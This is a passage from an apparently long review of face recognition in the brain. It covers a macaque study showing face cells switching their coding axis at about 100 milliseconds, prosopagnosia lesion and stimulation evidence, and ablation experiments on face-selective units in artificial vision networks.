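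Arcaro and colleagues used this result to argue against areas that process single categories in isolation. But it also complicates the account based on visual features. A hat above a body shares few visual features with a face, but its position is a good reason to expect one. A cell that responds to the hat is reasonably good at detecting where a monkey is likely to find a face, even though it detects eyes poorly.

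### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

The domain-general view predicts that if a single cell encodes every picture along one axis, mapping that axis with faces should give the same result as mapping it with objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this in three macaques, using probes that record from 384 contacts at once. The work came from the laboratory of Tsao, who had helped develop the axis code.

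The monkeys looked at more than a thousand photographs of faces and 1,392 of objects, each for 150 milliseconds. The researchers gave every picture a position in object space by passing it through AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify photographs, and reducing the activity in one of its later layers to 60 dimensions. They then calculated two axes for each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces.

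Averaged over the whole response, a cell's face axis and object axis were almost unrelated. In the two main dimensions of the space, the object axes consistently pointed towards the region where faces lie, as the domain-general view predicts, but the face axes of the same cells pointed in many directions. Neither axis could predict the cell's responses to the other category. The researchers ran the same analysis on face-selective units from AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction. There the two axes agreed, so the mismatch in the monkeys was not a side effect of the method.

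They then divided the response into windows of 20 milliseconds. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis matched the object axis. At around 100 milliseconds the face axis changed abruptly, in less than 20 milliseconds and at similar times across the population. In 62% of the cells in the middle patch, it clearly reversed direction in the two main dimensions of object space, so the faces that had driven a cell most strongly now drove it least. When the picture showed an object, the axis did not change.

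The reversal makes sense if the cells' task changes from detecting faces to telling them apart. The features that make something look like a face help with the first task but less with the second. In Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, Shi compared a cell's axis to a ruler. The cell first uses one that measures how face-like a picture is, then switches to one marked in finer facial features. One cell became sensitive to a combination of eye spacing, chin shape and complexion that had not affected it before. The population response also became sparser and more varied, with about 79 dimensions needed to account for 90% of its variation early on and 91 later.

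To test whether the new code was better for identifying individuals, the researchers reconstructed the faces from early and late activity.

- **With few cells**, early activity gave the better reconstructions. It concentrated on a small number of features that vary a lot between faces.
- **With many cells**, late activity was better, because different cells had become sensitive to different details.
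- **Across the switch**, reconstruction failed completely. A decoder trained on early activity could not read late activity, or the reverse.

The failure across the switch is the clearest sign that the code itself changed. Earlier studies had already found that category information arrives before identity information. In the 2006 recordings, category information peaked at 133 milliseconds and identity information at 192. But a fixed code could produce the same delay if the finer information took longer to arrive.

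A strong response was not enough to trigger the switch. Headless animal bodies made the cells fire more than some faces did, which fits Arcaro's findings, but only the faces caused the axes to change. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered the switch even though the cells responded weakly to them. Human and monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces less consistently, and illusory faces only weakly. The switch therefore separates faces from other stimuli that excite the cells better than the firing rate does. It may also explain how cells that respond to hats and sockets can still belong to a specialised system for faces.

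### Does the switch settle the dispute?

Shi and colleagues say that the cells begin with a general code, as Haxby and Vinken's group would expect, and then switch to one that applies only to faces, as Kanwisher would expect. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026) that proponents of the two theories had been looking at the same thing at different times. Vinken's group had compared face and object coding without analysing how the tuning changed over time. The fMRI signal builds up over seconds, so it would blend the two phases.

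Johannes Fahrenfort of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who was not involved in the study, said that finding a switch triggered only by certain stimuli was a clear advance. But he doubted that it had to be a shift from detection to discrimination, and suggested that it could reflect a change in perceptual organisation or in conscious experience. Shi replied that these could describe one phenomenon at different levels. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen. Tsao's group plans to train monkeys to report when they see a face.

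The cause of the switch is also uncertain. The researchers favour local connections within the patch as the explanation. The change came later in a patch nearer the front of the brain, so feedback from there could not have started it. A small artificial network with inhibition between neighbouring units also learned to reverse its responses in a similar way. But Tsao told The Transmitter that they lacked "clinching evidence" against top-down control.

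Most of the published figures come from a single session with one monkey, and the main analysis used 151 of the 563 units recorded in it. The researchers chose units that preferred faces and whose responses to both faces and objects fit an axis reasonably well. This selection is sensible for comparing axes, but the percentages apply only to units that met these criteria, not to all units in the patch. Sessions with the other two monkeys gave similar results.

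"General" also has a narrower meaning here than in Haxby's proposal. In the early phase a face cell uses the same axis for all pictures, but that axis points towards faces, so a code that is general in form can still do a specialised job. If most cells in the patch respond to roughly the same property, how face-like a picture is, they will be poor at telling a shoe from a bottle, because a population needs different axes to separate many items. This would fit the modest accuracy that Spiridon and Kanwisher found for objects in the FFA. However, the axes line up in only the two main dimensions, so the other 58 could still carry useful information about objects.

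A less publicised result favours Haxby's side. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for their own preferred stimuli, although the change was usually weaker and less consistent. The inferotemporal cortex may therefore switch to a specialised code for many kinds of object, with faces as the most developed case. That would answer the old complaint that theories of specialised areas don't explain how the brain represents objects such as shoes and chairs.

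AlexNet and similar networks, which pass information forward through fixed units, had predicted face cells well when researchers averaged the response over time, but they do not reproduce the switch. Grace Lindsay of New York University argued that neuroscientists should give up the strict idea of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response to each stimulus. The switch also weakens the simple version of the axis code, because no single set of weights describes a cell's response from start to finish.

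### Neurons in the human brain

Researchers can occasionally record from single human neurons when surgeons place electrodes in patients' brains for medical reasons. Shi and colleagues found that information about identity peaks after information about category, and they cite a 2023 paper by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga on neurons in the face-selective part of the human fusiform gyrus as consistent with this. It is unknown whether human neurons also switch their axes.

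Much more human data comes from the amygdala and hippocampus, which lie deeper in the temporal lobe and are important for emotion and memory. Some neurons there respond to many different pictures of one person, and a neuron that responds to Bill Clinton may also respond to Hillary Clinton. Such cells look like the opposite of an axis code, because the pictures are linked by knowledge about people rather than by appearance.

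Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, looked for an intermediate step. They recorded from 3,581 neurons in 19 patients across four experiments. In the main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 distinguished between identities. Fifty-three of these responded to one person and 102 to several, usually two or three.

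The researchers then used a face-recognition network to arrange the photographs by visual similarity on a two-dimensional map. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people whose photographs activated the neuron fell in one region of the map, so they shared features such as skin tone or eye shape. These neurons did not distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones, and each neuron's region predicted its response to new faces.

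Cao and colleagues call this a region-based code. Under the axis code, a macaque face cell fires more as a face moves along the cell's axis, whereas each of these neurons fires for faces inside a limited area, which covered between 2 and 10% of the map. Combining the responses of several axis cells could produce this pattern, so the region code is a plausible intermediate step between representing what a face looks like and remembering whose it is. The recordings do not show that the brain builds the code this way.

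The number of identity neurons may also be too high. The initial test had a 5% false-positive rate, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons could have passed by chance. The second test required a neuron to respond well above its average to at least one person, which would remove only some of these false positives. The total of 155 is far too many to be due to chance alone, and the researchers separately checked the reliability of the responses, but a sizable share of the 155 may not be selective for identity.

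The electrodes were in the amygdala and hippocampus, so the study cannot show whether the FFA is a module. It does suggest that the form of the code differs between brain areas. Neurons differed even within these memory areas. The researchers compared visual similarity with patients' ratings of how closely the celebrities were associated, and found that the responses of 16 neurons followed appearance alone, 6 association alone, 21 both and 19 neither.

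## Lesions and electrical stimulation of face-selective cortex

Testing whether the brain uses the information in the FFA requires interfering with the region. If FFA activity rises when a person recognises a face, the activity may be causing the recognition. But recognition might come first and raise the activity by increasing attention, or both might depend on a third area. If changing the FFA alone impairs recognition, only the first explanation remains. In practice, strokes and electric currents rarely affect just one functional region.

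Researchers look for dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation, such as when a patient can recognise objects but not faces, may arise just because faces are harder to recognise. Suppose one general-purpose system recognises everything, and needs 80% of its capacity for a face but only 40% for a mug. If damage leaves 60% of that capacity, the patient will still recognise mugs but not faces, even though no part of the system was specialised for faces.

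A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, in this case someone who has trouble recognising objects but not faces. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) described a man, C.K., who could not recognise many common objects after a head injury but recognised upright faces normally. The difficulty of faces cannot explain both kinds of case, because if faces were only harder to recognise than objects, damage severe enough to impair object recognition would impair face recognition too. C.K. did poorly with upside-down faces, however, so he probably needed his damaged object system for some tasks with faces.

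### Damage that affects faces

Prosopagnosia is the inability to recognise people by their faces. Barton, Duchaine and Albonico (2024), in *Imagery and perception in acquired prosopagnosia*, describe it as a loss of familiarity for previously seen faces, which wider problems with vision or memory cannot explain. Brain damage causes the acquired form. About 2% of people have a developmental form without such damage.

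*Selective impairment of facial recognition due to a haematoma* (Wada and Yamamoto, 2001) describes one of the most selective acquired impairments of face recognition, in a 67-year-old man who had had a haemorrhage. He could neither recognise familiar faces nor tell unfamiliar ones apart, but he could still read, recognise objects, find his way around and perceive other visual material normally. MRI showed damage limited to the right fusiform gyrus and the neighbouring lateral occipital region.

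The case is consistent with a face module in the right fusiform gyrus, but the tests of object recognition may have been too easy. Riddoch, Johnston and colleagues (2008) point out in *Are faces special?* that nobody formally tested whether the man could name items from categories whose members look alike, such as breeds of dog.

Riddoch and colleagues tested their own patient, F.B., more thoroughly. She was a store detective who lost the ability to recognise faces at the age of 30, after treatment for a malformed blood vessel. She could not name any of 30 famous faces that her husband said she had known. In a standard memory test she scored 21 out of 50 for faces, no better than guessing, and 49 out of 50 for words. People her age average 43.8 for faces, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so her score was more than six standard deviations below the mean.

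Her object recognition was intact even for fine distinctions within a category. She learned names for unfamiliar objects at a normal rate, although the objects had similar parts and differed only in how the parts were arranged, and she could name them from new viewpoints. She was much slower to learn names for faces. This is hard to explain if she had lost a general mechanism for telling similar things apart, although learning a few new objects is not the same as years of expertise.

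F.B.'s case is good evidence that face recognition can fail on its own, but her damage covered parts of four gyri, so it is poor evidence about which part of the cortex face recognition depends on. Wada and Yamamoto's patient had a better-defined lesion but took less demanding tests, so that case is weaker evidence that face recognition can fail on its own.

Haxby and colleagues suggested in 2001 that the damage behind prosopagnosia might cut connections. They also noted that the lesions tend to be large, and that nobody had shown that the critical part was the small region that responds most to faces. Later cases support the point about size. Barton and colleagues studied seven patients whose damage was confined to the right occipital and temporal lobes. All seven had also lost part of their left visual field, so their lesions must have extended into early visual cortex or the fibres that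 supply it.

In *Looking beyond the face area*, Cohen, Soussand and colleagues traced 44 published lesions that had caused prosopagnosia onto a standard brain. Only 29 touched the usual position of the right FFA. For each lesion, they used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the places where activity normally rises and falls with activity at the damaged spot.

All 44 locations were linked to the right FFA in this way, including the 15 that did not overlap it. The link was much weaker for 135 ordinary strokes and for 155 lesions that had caused other symptoms. Fewer of the prosopagnosia lesions were linked to other face-selective regions, such as the left FFA. The right FFA therefore seems to be central to face recognition, but damage elsewhere can also cause prosopagnosia. Cohen and colleagues suggest that each connected region may do a necessary part of face processing, or that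 distant damage may stop the FFA from working properly. The second possibility resembles Haxby's idea about cut connections.

The method is limited because it measures correlations in healthy brains rather than the patients' own connections, and because neighbouring parts of visual cortex tend to be active together anyway. Every lesion location was also linked to areas in the left frontal lobe, where activity fell as activity at the lesion location rose, so the FFA was not the only common factor. When the researchers tested their network on 31 new stroke patients, it overlapped with the lesions by an average of 18.25 cubic centimetres in patients with mild face problems and 4.56 in the rest. But lesion size predicted who had face problems almost as well, and few of these patients had difficulties with only one category.

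Other patients have lost face recognition even though their FFA is still face-selective. Riddoch and colleagues describe a woman with severe prosopagnosia and damage to the occipital cortex on both sides. Her FFA still responded more to faces than to scenes. Another patient, P.S., had an intact right FFA, but its signal no longer recovered normally when one face replaced another. Face selectivity in the FFA is therefore not enough for recognising faces. Most people with developmental prosopagnosia also have normal face selectivity in the right FFA, but Zhang, Liu and Xu found an impairment there when they analysed response patterns.

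### Knowing that a face is a face

Most people with prosopagnosia can see that they are looking at a face and can point to its eyes and mouth, but they do not know whose face it is. One inference is that people can detect a face using information outside the FFA but need the FFA to identify the person. This would fit the decoding experiments, in which researchers could still easily distinguish faces from objects after excluding the voxels that responded most strongly to faces.

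In the earlier example, a hundred weak units still classified 84.1% of pictures correctly without the strong one. Suppose a patient looks at each picture four times, and the noise also varies independently between looks. Averaging the looks doubles the separation between faces and objects from two standard deviations to four and raises accuracy to 97.7%, the same as a single look with the strong unit. A patient in a clinic can look for as long as necessary. But faces differ much less from each other than from objects, so extra looks might not make up for the damage when the task is to tell faces apart.

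If this is right, easy tests of detection will miss a real loss. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) gave monkeys a harder test, finding faces in natural scenes. When the researchers silenced neurons in a middle face patch by injecting a drug, the monkeys became worse at detecting faces, but not bodies or other objects. Injections outside the patch did not affect face detection. The patch therefore contributes to detection, at least when the task is demanding. The human cases show only that the brain can detect a plainly visible face without an intact FFA.

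Face identification can also fail for more than one reason. Barton and colleagues compared 23 patients whom they had studied over about 25 years. They tested perception with tasks such as picking out which of three faces had different spacing between its features. To test memory without showing any faces, they asked patients to imagine celebrities and answer questions about their appearance.

The twelve patients with damage only in the occipital lobe and towards the back of the temporal lobe had trouble perceiving the shape of faces, but little or no trouble imagining them. Two patients with damage at the front of the temporal lobe had severely impaired imagery but nearly normal perception. Four patients with damage in both areas had both problems. The first two groups show a double dissociation within prosopagnosia, although the second group had only two patients.

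*Lesions of the fusiform face area impair perception of facial configuration*, an earlier study of five patients, had also linked damage in this region to difficulty perceiving how facial features are arranged. Among Barton and colleagues' more recent patients, those with only anterior temporal damage could not recognise faces, even though functional scans showed that they still had their FFAs. This supports the division of labour that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had proposed between the FFA and the front of the temporal lobe.

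Damage to the front of the temporal lobe can impair recognition of people, not just of their faces. The review *Modality-Specific and Multimodal ‘Associative’ Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders* (2025) includes a patient, P.V., with extensive right temporal damage from encephalitis. P.V. could tell faces apart but could not identify them, was severely impaired at recognising voices, and had moderate difficulty identifying people by name. If P.V. had been tested only with faces, the impairment would have looked like a disorder of face recognition.

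### Stimulating the human fusiform gyrus

The electrodes that surgeons place in the brains of people with epilepsy can also deliver a weak current, which disturbs a much smaller area than most strokes do, and only while it is on.

*Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex* (Allison, Ginter and colleagues, 1994), published three years before Kanwisher's paper, reported recordings from the surface of the brain in 24 patients. Faces, but not scrambled faces, cars or butterflies, produced an electrical response, the N200, at small sites in the fusiform and inferior temporal gyri on both sides. Stimulating the same region often left patients temporarily unable to name familiar faces. The paper proposed that these sites were "face modules" among other small specialised regions.

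A patient who cannot name a face may still recognise the person but be unable to find the word. Stimulating parts of the left fusiform gyrus can disrupt naming in general. Parvizi and colleagues (2012) therefore asked a patient what he saw. He had two face-selective electrodes a centimetre apart on his right fusiform gyrus, at sites that matched two face-selective regions in his fMRI scan. When current passed between them, he reported that the faces of people in the room had "metamorphosed", while other objects looked the same. Sham stimulation did not change how faces looked, and neither did stimulating a nearby pair of electrodes that were not face-selective.

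But the same stimulation did not significantly impair the patient's ability to name famous faces shown on a computer. The current evidently changed how faces looked without removing the information he needed to identify them. Viewers may also notice different amounts of distortion in real faces and photographs, so the experiment does not show that identification is independent of the FFA.

Rangarajan and colleagues (2014) extended the method to ten patients, five with electrodes in the left hemisphere and five in the right. They found face-selective sites in both hemispheres, but only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. On the left, stimulating even strongly selective sites produced effects unrelated to faces, such as spots of light, so selectivity alone did not predict what a site contributed to perception.

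Schalk and colleagues (2017) tested the disputed question more directly, by stimulating the face-selective region while a patient looked at things that were not faces. The patient reported seeing illusory faces, which the researchers called "facephenes", on whatever he was viewing. Stimulating nearby sites that responded most strongly to colour produced rainbows instead. The object itself otherwise appeared unchanged. The researchers concluded that some cortical regions are involved in only one mental process, and warned against assuming that the brain uses whatever information scientists can decode.

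This is the best human evidence that later stages interpret activity in the region as a face. If the FFA's weak response to a box helped to represent the box, one might expect disturbing that response to alter the box's apparent shape. But the current drove many neurons at once, so its effect was more like the region's response to a face than a slightly altered response to a box. Changing the fine pattern of activity might have had a different effect. The evidence also comes from one patient's descriptions, and he could have missed a small change in the box while a face was appearing on it.

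### Stimulating and silencing face patches

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a picture obscured by visual noise showed a face or some other object. Stimulating clusters of face-selective neurons made the animals choose "face" more often, while stimulating other sites in the inferotemporal cortex did not. The bias increased with the neurons' selectivity for faces and with the size of the cluster.

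The stimulation had its strongest effect between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Shi and colleagues later found that face cells used one axis for all pictures during the same period, and the stimulation result agrees with their suggestion that this early activity helps with detection. However, a task that offers only "face" or "not a face" cannot show whether the monkeys saw a face or were merely inclined to report one, or whether stimulation affected their perception of particular objects.

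Moeller, Crapse, Chang and Tsao (2017) had monkeys judge whether two successive pictures were the same. Stimulating a face patch made the monkeys much more likely to judge two identical faces as different, but only when the electrode was near the centre of the patch. Stimulation did not change the perception of many other objects, but it did affect some, including apples, whose round shape is compatible with a face, and cartoon houses, which look slightly face-like. It also affected the perception of certain objects that did not activate the patch at all.

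Stimulation cannot easily distinguish between two explanations of the last result. If a low response is as informative as a high one, as Haxby's account holds, raising it should change what the monkey sees. But the current could also have added a face-like signal to a picture that the rest of the cortex was representing normally, much as a facephene appeared on the patient's box. Silencing the patch is a better test because it removes whatever weak response an object produces without adding a signal.

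Sadagopan and colleagues used a drug to silence a face-selective area, and object detection did not suffer. But finding a shoe in a scene is easier than telling it from a similar shoe, and Haxby's proposal mainly concerns the information that makes such distinctions possible. Silencing small areas can also have surprisingly little effect even on face perception. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) used light to suppress clusters of face neurons as monkeys judged whether a face was male or female, and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Since removing a cluster's strong response to faces had such a small effect, the loss of its weak response to objects could easily go undetected.

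### A triple dissociation

In healthy people, researchers can briefly disturb the cortex with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the scalp. The pulses weaken with depth, so they cannot selectively reach the FFA on the underside of the brain. Pitcher and colleagues (2009) instead targeted three regions near the surface of the right hemisphere: the occipital face area (behind the FFA), an area that responds most strongly to bodies, and one that responds most strongly to objects. Volunteers had to tell apart similar faces, bodies or objects.

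| Region stimulated | Faces | Bodies | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | Impaired | Spared | Spared |
| Extrastriate body area | Spared | Impaired | Spared |
| Lateral occipital area | Spared | Spared | Impaired |

Stimulating each region impaired one task and spared the other two, so neither the discomfort of the pulses nor differences in task difficulty can explain the pattern. The tasks also required participants to distinguish between members of the same category, which many patient studies had not tested. The result is strong evidence that nearby regions contribute differently to perception. It applies to the FFA only by analogy, since the pulses targeted the occipital face area.

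### Exclusive function or the largest contribution

Even a clean double dissociation does not show that a region has only one function. In the invented example below, two regions each contribute to recognising both faces and objects, but in different proportions.

| | Support for faces | Support for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 70 | 30 |
| Region B | 30 | 70 |
| Remaining after damage to A | 30 | 70 |
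| Remaining after damage to B | 70 | 30 |

Suppose region A supplies 70 of the 100 units of support for recognizing faces and 30 of the 100 for recognizing objects, region B supplies the rest, and a person needs 60 units to score normally on a test of either ability. Damage to region A then impairs face scores but leaves object scores normal, and damage to region B does the opposite. The two patients form a double dissociation even though both regions support both abilities. A harder test that required 90 units for a normal score would show that each patient had lost some of both abilities.

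How selective a deficit appears depends on the task. Riddoch and colleagues report that P.S. was slower and less accurate than other people at matching cars in one study, but performed normally with cars, birds, ships and chairs in another. Both results could be accurate if her impairment with objects was small and only the first task was sensitive enough to show it.

Compensation can also hide a region's contribution. Barton and colleagues' patients had lived with prosopagnosia for about 13 years on average, long enough for other areas to have taken over some of the lost function. The patients of Parvizi and Schalk are particularly useful because stimulation gives the brain no time to adapt. But current can spread into neighbouring tissue and along nerve fibres. Moeller, Freiwald and Tsao (2008) stimulated one face patch in monkeys inside a scanner and found that other face patches became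 active. A change in behaviour may therefore depend on the connected patches as much as on the one under the electrode, though spread does not explain why the effects are so often limited to faces.

Experiments that silence cortex outside the face patches have also given Haxby's side some support. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) silenced millimetre-sized parts of the macaque inferotemporal cortex while monkeys distinguished between pairs of objects. Each site produced its own combination of deficits, and sites close together produced similar ones. How well the neurons at a site distinguished the objects predicted which pairs the monkeys would have trouble with. In this experiment, the information that could be decoded from the neurons was a good guide to what the animal used, and its arrangement across the cortex resembled a map. Silencing parts of a face patch while monkeys distinguish between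 similar-looking shoes or bottles would test whether the patch's weak responses to those objects matter too.

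## Face-selective units in networks trained on images

In an artificial network, researchers can run this kind of silencing experiment in minutes. They can record every unit's response to every picture and switch off exactly the units they choose, with no current leaking into neighbouring tissue and no time for the network to compensate. They also choose the training goal, whereas nobody knows exactly what goals shaped the visual cortex. The results show what can happen in a system that learns to recognise pictures, but they don't establish whether it also happens in the brain.

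Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs. In most of these networks, the unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The early layers apply each small filter at every position in the picture, so researchers often treat all the copies of one filter as a single unit. AlexNet, the network that Shi and colleagues used to place pictures in object space, has five layers of this kind followed by layers without a spatial layout. The first of these, fc6, has 4,096 units.

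### An early disagreement about removing units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends more on its selective units than on the others. They measured selectivity with the kind of index physiologists use for face cells, which compares a unit's average response to its preferred class of picture with its average response to all other classes. They then set each unit's output to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network performed on new pictures.

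Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for classifying small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Selective units also showed no special importance in a much larger network that classified photographs into 1,000 categories. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a network by looking at such units could be misleading.

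Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each category separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

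Both findings hold because overall accuracy is an average across categories. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 23 ÷ 365 = 0.06 points. Suppose one unit adds 1 point of accuracy in every category, while another adds 50 points in one category and nothing in the rest. Removing the general unit lowers overall accuracy by 1 point, and removing the specialised one lowers it by 0.14. The specialised unit matters less to overall accuracy, though the network can hardly recognise one kind of place without it. F.B., the store detective who lost the ability to recognise faces, would also score almost normally on a test in which faces were one of 365 categories.

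Zhou and colleagues exaggerated the effect somewhat by selecting the worst-affected category after seeing the results, since the largest of 365 changes will look sizeable partly by chance. But chance does not explain why the worst-affected categories were the ones you would predict from each unit's preferred pictures. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most categories, some for particular categories and some for none.

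Removing units one at a time can also hide the importance of units that carry the same signal, a problem that decoding analyses share. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study whose results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when single units were removed, but suggested that selectivity was beneficial when many were removed together. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed a growing number of the units that mattered most to one category. Accuracy for that category fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

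Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units. To test this, researchers can train a network to classify pictures while rewarding it for having more selective units, or fewer (Meta AI, 2020). *Selectivity considered harmful* calls selectivity harmful in its title, but this refers to selectivity for the classes a network has to name. The unit that responds to beds is selective for a feature that helps to identify several classes, and Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not measure this kind of selectivity.

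### Selective units without category labels

Zhou's network learned from labelled pictures, so some units unsurprisingly specialised in things that help to predict the labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs without labels, using a method called Barlow Twins.

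For each photograph, the method makes two distorted copies and passes both through the network. It then correlates every output for one copy with every output for the other, over a batch of photographs. Training pushes each output's correlation with itself across the two copies towards 1, so that the network responds to both copies in the same way. It pushes the correlation between different outputs towards 0, so that each output carries different information. The trained network responds differently to each photograph, but its responses to pictures of the same kind of thing are still similar, because those pictures tend to look alike.

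Researchers call this family of methods contrastive, although some exclude Barlow Twins because it compares outputs rather than pictures. Prince and colleagues argue that it has the same effect. They also found units selective for all four categories they studied (faces, bodies, scenes and words) in a network with a more conventional contrastive goal, although fewer of those units preferred bodies.

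The researchers looked for selective units using the same pictures that had located selective areas in human volunteers. The set had 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. In layer fc6, 35.7% of units (about 1,460) were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and these units were mixed together.

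Some of this selectivity does not depend on learning. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* belongs to a line of work on what networks with random connections can do, and earlier researchers had reported face-selective units in such networks. Prince and colleagues found that 14.6% of fc6 units passed the test in an untrained network. But these units' preferences were much weaker and, unlike those of the trained units, did not carry over to a new set of colour pictures. The untrained units were probably responding to incidental differences between the picture sets, such as contrast. With 288 pictures per category, a statistical test can detect very small differences, so a count of selective units means little unless their preferences are also tested on new pictures.

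### What happens without the face units

Prince and colleagues trained their network without labels, so they had to add a readout to test recognition. They froze the network and trained this readout, a final set of connections, to sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also penalised the total size of the readout's connections, which pushes most of them close to zero. With this penalty, 85.4% of the connections were negligible, compared with 5.4% without it, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The correct category ranked among the top five 61.5% of the time.

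This readout is sparse only relative to the size of the layer. The remaining 14.6% of connections come to about 600 units for each category, so the readout for dogs, for example, uses far more than a few highly selective units.

The researchers then set the output of every face-selective unit in all seven layers to zero at once and measured how accuracy changed for each of the 1,000 categories. They did the same for the units selective for bodies, scenes and words. ImageNet has no category for faces, so silencing the face-selective units lowered accuracy in categories where faces or similar features are useful.

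| Units removed | Categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Breeds of dog; "seat belt" and "cradle", whose pictures contain people |
| Body-selective | Animals and clothing |
| Scene-selective | Some places and large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects; "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" |

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten categories that depended on them most, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on those categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using half of the test pictures and measured the changes in accuracy on the other half, which avoids the selection problem in the earlier work on single units.

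They also compared the complete lists of 1,000 losses. The average correlation between two lists was 0.02, and the correlation between the lists for faces and scenes was −0.21. The lists would have been similar if removing any group of units mainly hurt the categories that were hardest to begin with. Removing the same number of units at random did not produce meaningful differences between categories. The distinct patterns of loss are the network's equivalent of the dissociations neurologists look for in patients, and they appeared without built-in modules or special training for faces.

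The more strongly a category had activated a group of units, the more accuracy the network lost on that category when those units were removed. The correlation was −0.57 on average, so activation accounted for about a third of the variation in the losses. If the brain works like this network, a weak response, such as the FFA's response to a shoe, contributes something, but usually much less than a strong one.

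However, the experiment is biased against weak responses. Suppose a unit responds at 9 to a dog and at 0 to a shoe. Switching the unit off changes the network's response to the dog but not to the shoe, because the unit's output for the shoe was already zero. That zero might still be informative, since a response of 9 to the shoe could have led the readout to mistake it for a dog. A fair test of Haxby's argument would have to raise these low responses, as electrical stimulation does in the brain. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that the link between activation and importance partly reflects the rule that units pass on only positive signals.

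### Predicting the response of the brain

To find out whether the network's selective units resemble the brain's selective areas, the researchers used brain scans taken while eight people looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They predicted each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the responses of the network's units, and tested the predictions on 515 photographs not used to fit the weights.

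With enough freedom, such a weighted sum can fit almost anything. Suppose a face voxel responds at 3 to a portrait and 1 to a landscape, and a scene unit responds at 0 and 2. The voxel's response is 3 minus the unit's, so a scene unit with a weight of −1 predicts the face voxel perfectly. When Prince and colleagues put no limits on the weights, units selective for any of the four categories predicted the face areas fairly well. They therefore allowed only positive weights, penalised the use of many units, and predicted each area only from units selective for the same category.

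The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the measurements. The middle column is for a region's average response to each photograph, and the last column is for how much its response patterns differed between the two photographs in each of the 132,355 possible pairs.

| Region | Average response | Differences between patterns |
|---|---|---|
| FFA (faces) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Parahippocampal place area (scenes) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
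| Extrastriate body area (bodies) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Visual word form area (words) | 0.28 | 0.41 |

A network trained only to tell 3,372 people apart by their faces was worse at predicting responses in the FFA, scoring 0.32 and 0.16, although it was very good at its own task. This may not count against the idea that the FFA identifies faces, because the test photographs showed everyday scenes, and most of the variation in the FFA's response probably came from whether a photograph contained a face at all. Nothing in the network's training, which used only faces, required it to learn that distinction. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well their model predicts the differences between one face and another.

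### How far the two sides are reconciled

Prince and colleagues propose that Haxby's side of the dispute was right about what units respond to, and Kanwisher's side was right about readout. On their account, the units in a layer must together distinguish every picture from every other, so a face unit's preferences depend on what the other units do, and information about categories is spread across the layer. They argue that "Distributed representation does not entail distributed functional readout", because recognising any one category depends on a limited set of units, and damage to that set produces a selective deficit.

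The argument shows that a single population can contain widespread information about categories and still have selective deficits. Haxby's decoding results therefore don't refute specialised function, and prosopagnosia doesn't refute a shared code.

It is weaker as a claim about the brain, because the researchers made the readout sparse by penalising connections, and nobody has shown that the later stages of human vision read the ventral temporal cortex in this way. The selective deficits also appeared with an ordinary readout that used nearly all the connections, so they do not depend on sparsity. The ordinary readout was slightly more accurate, so the extra connections helped a little, as in the earlier example of a reader that combined one strong unit with a hundred weak ones. It is not known whether that gain would justify the extra wiring in a brain.

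### Does a face area need a face task?

Dobs, Martinez, Kanwisher and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, reached a different explanation of why face areas exist. They trained one network to recognise both individual people and objects. Miao (2025), who reused the network to study how it recovers from damage, gives its training set as 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. For each task, Dobs and colleagues looked for the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced performance on that task.

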